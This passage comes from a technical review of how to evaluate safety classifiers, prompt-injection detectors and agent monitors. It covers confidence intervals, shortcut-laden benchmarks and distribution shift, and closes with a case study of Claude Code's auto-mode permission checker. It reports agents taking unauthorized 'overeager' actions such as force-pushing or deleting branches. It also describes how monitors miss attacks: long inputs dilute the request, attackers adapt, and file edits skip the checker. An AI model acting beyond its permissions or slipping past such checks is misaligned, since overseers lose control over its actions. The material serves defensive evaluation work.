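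Resampling individual runs instead of whole scenarios would treat runs of the same scenario as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. However, the clustered bootstrap can't show variation that is missing from the test data. With no successes in 720 attempts, every resample also has none, and the interval is 0% to 0%.

It also fails when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from a clustered bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 85% with 10 templates, 53% with two code repositories and 0% with one. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 sources, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For simple averages, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

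### Comparing two checkers on the same cases

Suppose checker A misses 30 of 200 unsafe cases and checker B misses 20. If each had its own set of 200 cases, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.13, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 13% of the time between equally good checkers. But if both judged the same cases, the evaluator can use more information (these counts are invented):

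| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 165 | 5 |
| A misses | 15 | 15 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 cases on which the checkers disagree. If the checkers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would then occur about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. Some unsafe actions are hard for any checker, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison.

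A simpler approximation works when there are many disagreements. Chandrahas (2026) uses it for 25 or more in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations. The approximation subtracts 1 from the difference between the two disagreement counts, squares the result and divides by the sum of the counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers and auto mode judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The statistic is 793² / 806, or about 780, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the test assumes that the 1,053 cases are independent, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the cases included.

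An evaluator should run McNemar's test separately on the safe cases to compare the two checkers' false blocks. If the cases come in groups, a clustered bootstrap of the difference between the checkers is safer.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. For catch-or-miss results, an 80% chance of finding a significant difference requires about this many unsafe cases:

cases = 7.85 × (share of disagreements − difference²) / difference²

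If the checkers disagree on 10% of cases and their true miss rates differ by 5 points, as in the table, the test needs about 306 cases to detect the difference reliably. A test with 200 cases would often fail to detect it.

When you compare many checkers, some pairs will differ by chance. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 questions, which gives 36 pairs to compare. After correcting for that number of comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas didn't have the models' answers to individual questions and so couldn't run a paired test, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

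### Choosing on the test set

All these intervals assume that nobody used the test cases to choose the classifier being tested. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts for a checker on 100 unsafe cases, and every prompt has a true miss rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will, by luck, show a miss rate of about 6% on average, and its Wilson interval will typically be centered too low. Using the test cases to choose a model or a threshold has the same effect.

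The 17% for auto mode may be somewhat optimistic because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the 52 cases and also used them to compare versions of the checker that saw different parts of the session. Anthropic doesn't mention a separate set of real cases for the final figure.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting a model for a test. It recommends three separate sets: a handful of items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result. It also recommends calculating the required number of items in advance and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, but not safeguard testing, where the same reasons for keeping the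 sets separate apply.

The percentages are only a starting point, as the guidance states, and they work poorly for small safety tests. A quarter of 52 cases is 13, and even a perfect result on 13 cases leaves an upper bound of 21% on the error rate. With so few unsafe cases, it is better to tune on synthetic ones and save all the real ones for the final test.

Related test cases should stay on the same side of the split. Qiu first split the math templates separately within each difficulty level, so most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Qiu then had to redo the split by original question. For a permission checker, all variants of an incident should go into the same set.

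### What error bars leave out

A confidence interval applies to new cases drawn from the same workload. If all 2,995 unsafe cases in a test are file deletions, catching every one supports a miss rate below 0.1% for similar deletions but gives no bound for leaked passwords. The interval is also valid only if the labels are correct, and it doesn't account for how the cases were found. Auto mode's 52 actions were all denied by an employee or flagged afterwards, so the 9% to 30% range applies to actions that people notice.

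## Testing on data the classifier has not seen

A deployed classifier often receives inputs that differ from its test data, and its error rates on them can be far outside the test's confidence interval. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One type of classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, but 0.912 when it was tested on datasets left out of training. Its chance of ranking a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one was therefore 8.8% instead of 0.4%.

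### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Evaluators usually shuffle a dataset, train the classifier on most of the cases and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this several times, setting aside a different part of the dataset for testing each time. The classifier has not seen the test cases, but they closely resemble the training cases because they come from the same dataset.

Suppose a developer trains and tests a classifier on a collection of jailbreaks, all harmful, and a company's old emails, all safe. The classifier can get every test case right by checking whether the text has a subject line. Because it has only learned to recognize emails, it will allow a hostile instruction that arrives in one. Many real benchmarks have similar shortcuts. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies one of these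 datasets also reveals the label. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from a language model's internal activations.

Templates cause the same problem within a single dataset, because a random split puts examples built from the same template in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can memorize which templates go with which label.

AgentDrift is a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in material they read. Abbasi and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words in each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on it. The strongest sign of a safe session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the safe training sessions and under 5% of the hijacked ones. The year has nothing to do with hijacking, and it was predictive only because the benchmark's generator used different templates for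 safe and hijacked sessions. Removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other template words also distinguished the two kinds of session. Deleting suspicious cues one at a time is therefore unlikely to fix such a benchmark.

### Harder splits

An evaluator can instead put whole groups of related cases on one side of the split. These are the main options, roughly from easiest to hardest:

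| Split | New in the test | Still shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | individual cases | templates, tasks, tools and source |
| By task | whole tasks | tools and source |
| By tool | some or all of the tools | source and the way attacks were built |
| By domain | a field such as banking, with its tools | the method that generated the cases |
| By dataset | one complete source | often the kinds of attack |
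| New benchmark | source, tools and often the definition of "unsafe" | little beyond the general problem |

The best way to split training and test data depends on what will change in deployment. If a company gives its agents new tools every month, a split by tool is more informative than a split by task. For a guard model that will screen text from many unknown sources, holding out whole datasets matches deployment more closely.

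### Unseen tasks, tools and domains

Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors that score recordings of finished agent sessions. The behavior model uses ten features that don't name any tools, such as the session's length and the number of different tools used. The combined model adds a count of how often the agent used each tool. The sequence model, a small neural network, uses the same ten features and the tool names in order. The researchers set each detector's threshold at the score that flags 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

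In AgentDrift, unseen tasks made no measurable difference to any detector's AUROC. Neither did unseen names and companies, although 99.3% of test sessions in the original split shared these details with a training session. But Abbasi and colleagues cite an earlier study, MCPShield, in which a detector based on tool names and similar metadata fell from an AUROC of 0.898 to 0.640 when the test tasks were new. In AgentDrift, all tasks within a domain use the same tools, so a detector that relies on familiar tools still finds them in new tasks.

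To test unfamiliar tools separately, the researchers hid tool names at test time without changing anything else:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Safe sessions flagged, all known | Safe sessions flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

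The ranking of the three detectors in the standard test reverses when the tools are new. The curves cross when between 48% and 78% of tool calls use a known tool, so a deployment where half of the tools are new may do better with the detector that scored worst in the standard test.

The reversal comes from inputs that did not appear in training. The sequence model replaces every unfamiliar tool name with an "unknown" token, but no training session contained that token, so the model never learned how to handle it. When the researchers left a domain out of training, the unknown tokens raised the logits of safe sessions by about 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds of "hijacked" by nearly 700.

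This is easy to fix. The researchers trained another version of the sequence model with a random 20% of tool names replaced by the unknown token, a technique called dropout. With no tools known, its AUROC was 0.794, though the behavior model still ranked sessions better. The new version flagged no more than 7% of safe sessions, however many tools were known, and did slightly better than the original when all of them were.

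Leaving a whole domain, such as medicine or web browsing, out of training produced similar reversals on AgentDrift. The sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.92–0.97 to 0.64–0.74, depending on the domain. A similar test on recorded sessions from AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behavior models. AgentDrift may exaggerate the effect because no two of its domains share a tool.

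A detector can also rank sessions well in a new domain even though its threshold no longer works there, and an evaluator who checks only AUROC will miss the problem. One detector converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so it can still process unfamiliar tool names. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every new domain, but the share of safe sessions it flagged rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in web browsing, and its recall fell to 34.5% in banking.

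Operators can reset a threshold without labels by choosing one that gives the usual alert rate on new traffic. Doing this with 200 sessions from each new domain cut the combined model's false alarms substantially, but at a 2% attack rate it left the sequence model with a recall of only 12% to 27%. A new threshold can limit the number of alerts, but it doesn't change how the model ranks sessions.

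### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, works like this:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Six of the datasets come with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy with and without training on the same source:

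| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps mean little, but several gaps are very large. The Enron dataset contains only harmless emails, so all its errors are false alarms, and they rise from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron is left out of training. On Dolly, a set of ordinary requests to a language model, the probe raised false alarms on only 0.4% of prompts even when Dolly was left out, so an average over the two datasets would not reflect the error rate on either.

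Overall AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, including 8.4 points for Llama. Fomin calculated these drops by pooling the scores from all rounds, each of which used a differently trained classifier. Some of the drop may therefore come from classifiers scoring on different scales rather than from worse ranking within a dataset. Differences in scale would still matter to an operator who has to choose one threshold for all inputs.

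The results for a single dataset also varied with the language model. When Fomin trained probes without InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks and the probe on the small model Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Cross-validation with random splits would not have revealed this difference, because its AUROC was above 0.99 for every model.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down into features, each meant to represent one concept, and examined the 50 with the largest weights in the classifier. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight by more than half. By this definition, 28% of the 50 features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% were for Gemma 3 27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give 14% to 56% for Llama.

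Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the gap, but Fomin does not claim to have shown this. Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training cases more weight, did not close the gap either. The best improved accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75. Identifying the dataset and identifying an attack seem to depend partly on the same information, so removing what identifies the dataset also makes attacks harder to detect.

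The method's results also depend on which datasets the evaluator has. If several share the same attack templates, leaving one out is an easy test. If all the datasets are stranger than real traffic, the results may be too pessimistic.

### Moving to a new benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues went a step further and tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,686 recorded sessions from AgentDojo. The two benchmarks have different tools, attacks and definitions of a hijacked session. The last column is a control, in which the researchers trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks there:

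| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck (not trained on either) | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing when tested on AgentDojo. In the control, which trained the detectors on AgentDojo itself, most of them could tell the classes apart. Their failure after training on AgentDrift therefore wasn't due to a lack of information in AgentDojo's sessions. The exception was the behavior model, which was fairly weak on AgentDojo even after training there.

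The word-based detector has the highest score on both benchmarks, but it learned different shortcuts on each. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no safe ones. They also appear in 94.7% of sessions where an attack failed, so the detector mostly recognizes attempted attacks rather than successful ones. At the threshold set on AgentDrift, where it raised no false alarms, it flagged none of the AgentDojo sessions.

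AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, is the exception. It prompts a general-purpose language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the material in which attackers plant instructions. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had itself evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Still, they suggest that the other detectors failed because they had trained on a single benchmark, not because the task is impossible.

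General-purpose models are still sensitive to the prompt, as Hu's test with swapped answer letters showed. Fomin tried four prompts that used Llama 3.1 8B to detect planted instructions. Depending on the prompt, the model caught 11% to 93% of them and flagged 1.4% to 18.9% of harmless text.

Some trained classifiers also do well on outside data. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes a safety classifier for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. Its AUROC was 0.94 on its own test data, 0.91 on attack traffic from a public dataset and 0.89 on real roadside records, some of which the researchers had altered to look like attacks. They used their own method to make the alterations, so this last test was not entirely new to the classifier. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 3.1% and a miss rate of 4.2%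 for that test. A classifier with those rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.93, not 0.89, so the rates probably describe the whole system and not the classifier alone.

Guard models seem to perform more consistently when they are trained on a wider range of data. Pham and colleagues found that AgentDoG, a guard for records of agents' actions, did best on that format but was weaker when a case came with a written policy. PolicyGuard did well on one of the policy benchmarks but failed on the agent records. Pham and colleagues' own guard, trained on many formats, did reasonably well on all of them.

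### Rare attacks and the mix of safe cases

AlignmentCheck ranks AgentDojo sessions well, but most of its alerts would still be false in a deployment with few attacks. The precisions below are calculated by Bayes' rule, assuming that 2% of sessions are hijacked. With Llama as the model, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17% of safe ones, for a precision of 0.096. With Claude, it flagged only 4% of safe AgentDojo sessions, for a precision of 0.32, but 31% of safe AgentDrift sessions, for a precision of 0.054. The same monitor with the same prompt was therefore about six times as precise on one benchmark as on the other.

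The combined model is the detector mentioned earlier whose precision depended heavily on the mix of safe cases. AgentDrift has two kinds of these, ordinary sessions and "hard negatives", which are safe but resemble attacks. The model's recall is 77% in every row, and 2% of sessions are hijacked:

| Safe sessions in the test | Share wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
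| Test mix, 27% of them hard | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

With the test mix, 1,000 sessions would produce about 15 correct alerts and 188 false ones. A developer could considerably raise its published precision by testing on easier safe sessions, without changing the detector or the attack rate.

Published evaluations rarely let a reader check any of this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal agents. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the data, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC. Three did not test any distribution shift, and the other eight tested it only in a limited form, such as new tasks. Six did not test on a second benchmark, and the other five did so only partially. The audit was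 not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

At the end of the paper, Abbasi and colleagues give seven recommendations for such tests:

- Report precision at a fixed threshold and at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with AUROC and a version of average precision adjusted to those rates.
- Describe the safe cases, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
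- State what share of tool calls in each split use a known tool, and include a split where many tools are new.
- Set thresholds without using test data, and report how they hold up on each test set. If tools may be new in use, train with dropout on the tool names.
- Include a simple word-based classifier, because a high score from it suggests that the benchmark has shortcuts. Also change any cues that an attacker controls and test again.
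- Accompany every test on a new benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark, and say how unsuccessful attacks are labeled.
- Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using the decision rule they come with.

The way unsuccessful attacks are labelled can considerably affect a classifier's measured performance. Adding 4,987 of them to AgentDojo's safe sessions raised the combined model's AUROC from 0.47 to 0.63, but the model still couldn't separate hijacked sessions from ordinary ones.

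These recommendations are sensible, and most take little effort. The control takes more, because it requires enough labeled sessions from the second benchmark to train on. An operator who only wants to know whether a detector works on the company's own traffic can skip the control and label a sample of that traffic instead.

### Longer inputs

Changes within one source can matter as much as a new source. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of program code. The inputs were close to a million tokens long:

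| Classifier | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of the average in a million-token input. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the code still outweighs the request. The redesigned probe takes the highest weighted average over any window of ten tokens, so code outside that window can't lower the score. However, taking the maximum also gives a long input more chances to raise a false alarm. The design mentioned earlier that flagged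 82% of harmless long prompts also took a maximum.

Training on long inputs gave the attention probe the lower miss rate of the two probes, but made training 22 times as expensive. No classifier in the comparison was best under every kind of shift. For example, the redesigned probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

### Text written by people and by machines

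*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector trained on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. On other posts from the same forums, it had 97% accuracy, 98% precision and 96% recall. When Zhang and Ren tested it on 20,000 labeled texts from the logs of a company's language models, accuracy rose to 99%, but precision fell to 30% and recall to 36%.

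The published rates are consistent with 89 cases of self-harm among the 20,000 texts, of which the detector caught 32 while raising 74 false alarms. A program that flagged nothing would have been slightly more accurate. The detector flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in the logs (0.4%) than in the test (1.8%), although Zhang and Ren blame too many false refusals for making such detectors almost unusable. Precision fell because self-harm was so rare in the logs. Even with its original error rates, the detector would have had a precision of only about 20% on them. The detector itself got worse in recall, which fell to 36%.

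One possible reason is that language models write differently from people on Reddit. When the researchers had a model paraphrase the forum posts, recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-alarm rate hardly changed. In one published example, the paraphrase left out several sentences of the original, so some of the drop may come from lost content rather than the change in style.

The classifier improved a great deal when the researchers retrained it with false alarms from the logs added as a third class. Recall on the logs rose to 93% and precision to 82%. But the added training cases came from the same logs as the test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on logs from another company.

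### When the underlying model changes

A classifier that reads a language model's embeddings or activations can fail when the model is updated, even if the texts stay the same, because the update changes the numbers the classifier receives. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier read. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong labels had a confidence above 0.8.

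This kind of noise pushes some logits up and others down without making them smaller on average. Many cases therefore end up far from the threshold but on the wrong side of it. An operator who watched only the average confidence might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how easily this happens in practice. The paper describes the noise as tiny, about 2% of an embedding's length. But its formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of roughly 900 numbers, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. Real updates may also change embeddings differently, according to an appendix. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every update ruins a classifier. However, retesting on labeled cases after each update takes little effort, and confidence scores are no substitute for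 it.

### Error rates by subject area

A classifier can have a low average error rate and still be nearly unusable in one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much more advanced one. If a tenth of users' chemistry questions were advanced, the overall rate would be about 4%, but a research chemist would have about one question in four blocked. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones interpreted the material poorly.

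Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that most guard models are built for general conversation and leave language models vulnerable to harmful content full of technical jargon. They built ExpGuard, a specialized guard model, to address this.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put eight sets of medical questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which refused between 8% and 99.4% of them, depending on the set. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's classifiers screened every prompt for subjects such as biology, and any flagged prompt was refused outright if it came through Anthropic's programming interface, which these researchers used. The refusal rates therefore mostly measure how the classifiers behaved.

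In one set of 1,273 exam questions for doctors, the model refused 222 (17%). The published breakdown implies that it refused about 30% of the questions from the first stage of the exam, which covers basic science, and only about 3% of the rest. All the questions are harmless, but the basic-science ones are closer to the biology that the classifiers are meant to guard.

A high false-block rate in one subject can also be a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safety margin in which the classifier blocks content that is very likely benign. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic redrew the boundary in August 2026 and cut biology blocks by about 85%. The figures from Okonkwo and colleagues predate that change, so a new evaluation would have to measure both error rates again for each subject.

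### People who adapt to the classifier

People who send unsafe requests notice what a classifier blocks, try something else, and repeat whatever works. None of these tests account for that. Over time, a growing share of unsafe requests are the kind the classifier misses, so recall on any fixed test set comes to overstate recall in deployment. Holding out a whole dataset doesn't solve this problem, because nobody wrote that dataset with this classifier in mind. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that only one tested attackers who adapt. Their own detectors relied partly on a property of sessions that attackers can easily change. When the researchers changed it, the sequence model's recall fell to zero, though they did not check whether the changed attacks would still have worked on an agent.

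Even without adaptation, new prompts can be much harder than published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. With only 145 new prompts, the 95% interval for the 33.8% figure is about 27% to 42%, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

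The guards may have seen the public prompts in training, as Young suggests, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Harmful prompts make up 93% of the new set and only 62% of the public one, so a guard that tends to allow prompts would score worse on the new set even without memorization. The new prompts may also be harder. A better test of memorization would compare public prompts with new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

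Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points between the two sets. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalize, but the size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing a guard, because a guard that is equally bad on both sets has no gap. Recall and the false-block rate on the new prompts are more useful. Evaluators need to keep writing new prompts, because developers can train on the old ones once they are public.

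## One permission checker, several error rates: Claude Code's auto mode

Published miss rates for the permission checker in Claude Code's auto mode range from 6% to 81%. Anthropic measured 6% on synthetic data leaks and 17% on real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for. Two groups of outside researchers then tested auto mode on deliberately vague requests and measured 81% and 54%. When the second group wrote the missing rules into the requests, the checker missed 8%. These figures are compatible because the tests used different cases and labels and gave the checker different information. In the test that produced the 81%, more than a third of the actions never reached the checker.

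### What reaches the checker

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode handles an agent's actions in three ways. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, and so does any action that the user's settings allow. Claude Code ignores settings that would allow almost anything, such as a rule permitting every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker. Edits to files in the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

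The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This makes it harder to manipulate but hides useful facts from it. If a user never mentioned "job abc123", the checker can't tell whether the agent looked that job up or made it up. Anthropic compared other combinations of inputs on a set of real unauthorized actions. A version that also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs did worse. A version that received only the tool calls missed fewer unauthorized actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

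The checker's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, along with a few exceptions. Under its strict standard for consent, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block the cancellation, because that job may be the wrong one or belong to someone else.

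The decision has two stages. The first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic has changed the system since March. According to its current documentation, the checker runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6 and also receives the project's standing instructions from the CLAUDE.md file. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks up the state of the repository and passes it to the checker. Repeated blocks no longer end a run when there is no user to ask. Evaluations from different months have therefore tested somewhat different checkers.

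### Anthropic's March 2026 results

Anthropic used three datasets. The first contains the 10,000 ordinary tool calls made by its employees' agents. The second contains the 52 real unsafe actions, which an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards. Anthropic calls these actions "overeager" because the agent tried to solve the user's problem by doing something the user had not authorized. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, for example by hiding passwords in a web address sent to an outside server.

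| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Dividing one row by the other gives the second stage's own performance on the cases it received. It cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught. These calculations have to use the percentages rather than case counts, because 6.6% of 52 cases isn't a whole number.

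Overeager actions are harder to catch than leaks because judging them depends more on what the user agreed to. Sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong under almost any request, so the command alone is usually enough to identify it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the checker treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the checker treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

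The 17% is the less certain of the two headline figures, with an interval of 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file searches and edits that skip the checker. If only a third of the calls reached the checker, blocking 0.4% of all calls would mean blocking 1.2% of those it checked.

Anthropic considers the 17% a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every command. In August, it reported different figures from later tests on other cases, including a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research and no successes in 720 prompt injection attempts.

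### AmPermBench: 253 actions from vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent evaluation. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the request is, how many targets it covers, and whether it concerns a test or production system. For canceling a job, the most explicit prompt is "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while the vaguest is only a remark that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

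In the reference answers, an action is unsafe if it affects anything other than the prompt's permitted targets, which are those that match the right ticket, owner and environment. A language model, Claude Opus, labeled each action by comparing it with the list of permitted targets. A human annotator checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for this comparison, but 88% agreement on two labels can't give a kappa above 0.76. The 0.82 probably covers all four combinations of safe or unsafe and blocked or allowed, although the log already records whether auto mode blocked the action.

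The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 115 | 142 | 19.0% |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 | 19.8% |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions (95% interval: 74% to 87%). It also blocked safe actions about as often as unsafe ones, so on this workload its decisions gave no information about which actions exceeded the user's permission.

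#### The edits that nobody checked

Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which skip the checker. Separating them from the other 160 gives two very different groups:

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the checker | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Gate coverage, the share of consequential actions that the checker receives at all, was 160/253, or 63%. For unsafe actions alone, it was 91/142, or 64%. Coverage limits recall directly:

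recall of the whole system = coverage of unsafe actions × recall on the actions judged

Here that is 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.19. A perfect checker judging the same actions would still have missed 36% of the unsafe ones. A checker that missed 17% of the unsafe actions it judged would have missed about 47% overall.

The researchers ran the agent in isolated containers where stand-ins replaced the real tools, and the lists of jobs, services and stored objects were files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command for canceling a job, it edited the list, but it wasn't trying to avoid the checker. On a normal cluster, deleting a line from a local file wouldn't cancel anything, so unchecked edits probably do less damage in ordinary programming than they did in the test. The gap is more realistic for teams whose project files control live systems. Even there, a change often takes effect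 only when someone runs another command, which the checker would normally receive.

Unchecked edits can also make the checker look better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones than it is. In the job-cancellation tasks, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions (47%) and 6 of 57 safe ones (11%). But 40 of the safe actions and 2 of the unsafe ones were file edits that ran automatically. Among the actions that the checker judged, it blocked 15 of 30 unsafe ones (50%) and 6 of 17 safe ones (35%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

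#### Tasks, targets and the comparison with 17%

The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks with all checks off and 32.8% with auto mode on, a difference of four tasks. Ji and colleagues credit the checker with blocking unauthorized restarts of production services. Safe completions in the restart tasks did rise by five, but the checker correctly blocked only one action in those tasks. With a single run per prompt, most of the gain could be ordinary variation between runs.

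They also found that auto mode missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range of targets. One explanation is that the checker reacts to how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether the user permitted each target. However, the mix of tasks also changed with the number of targets, and the pattern was weaker within individual tasks. The two confidence intervals overlap between 83% and 89%, although the paper says they don't.

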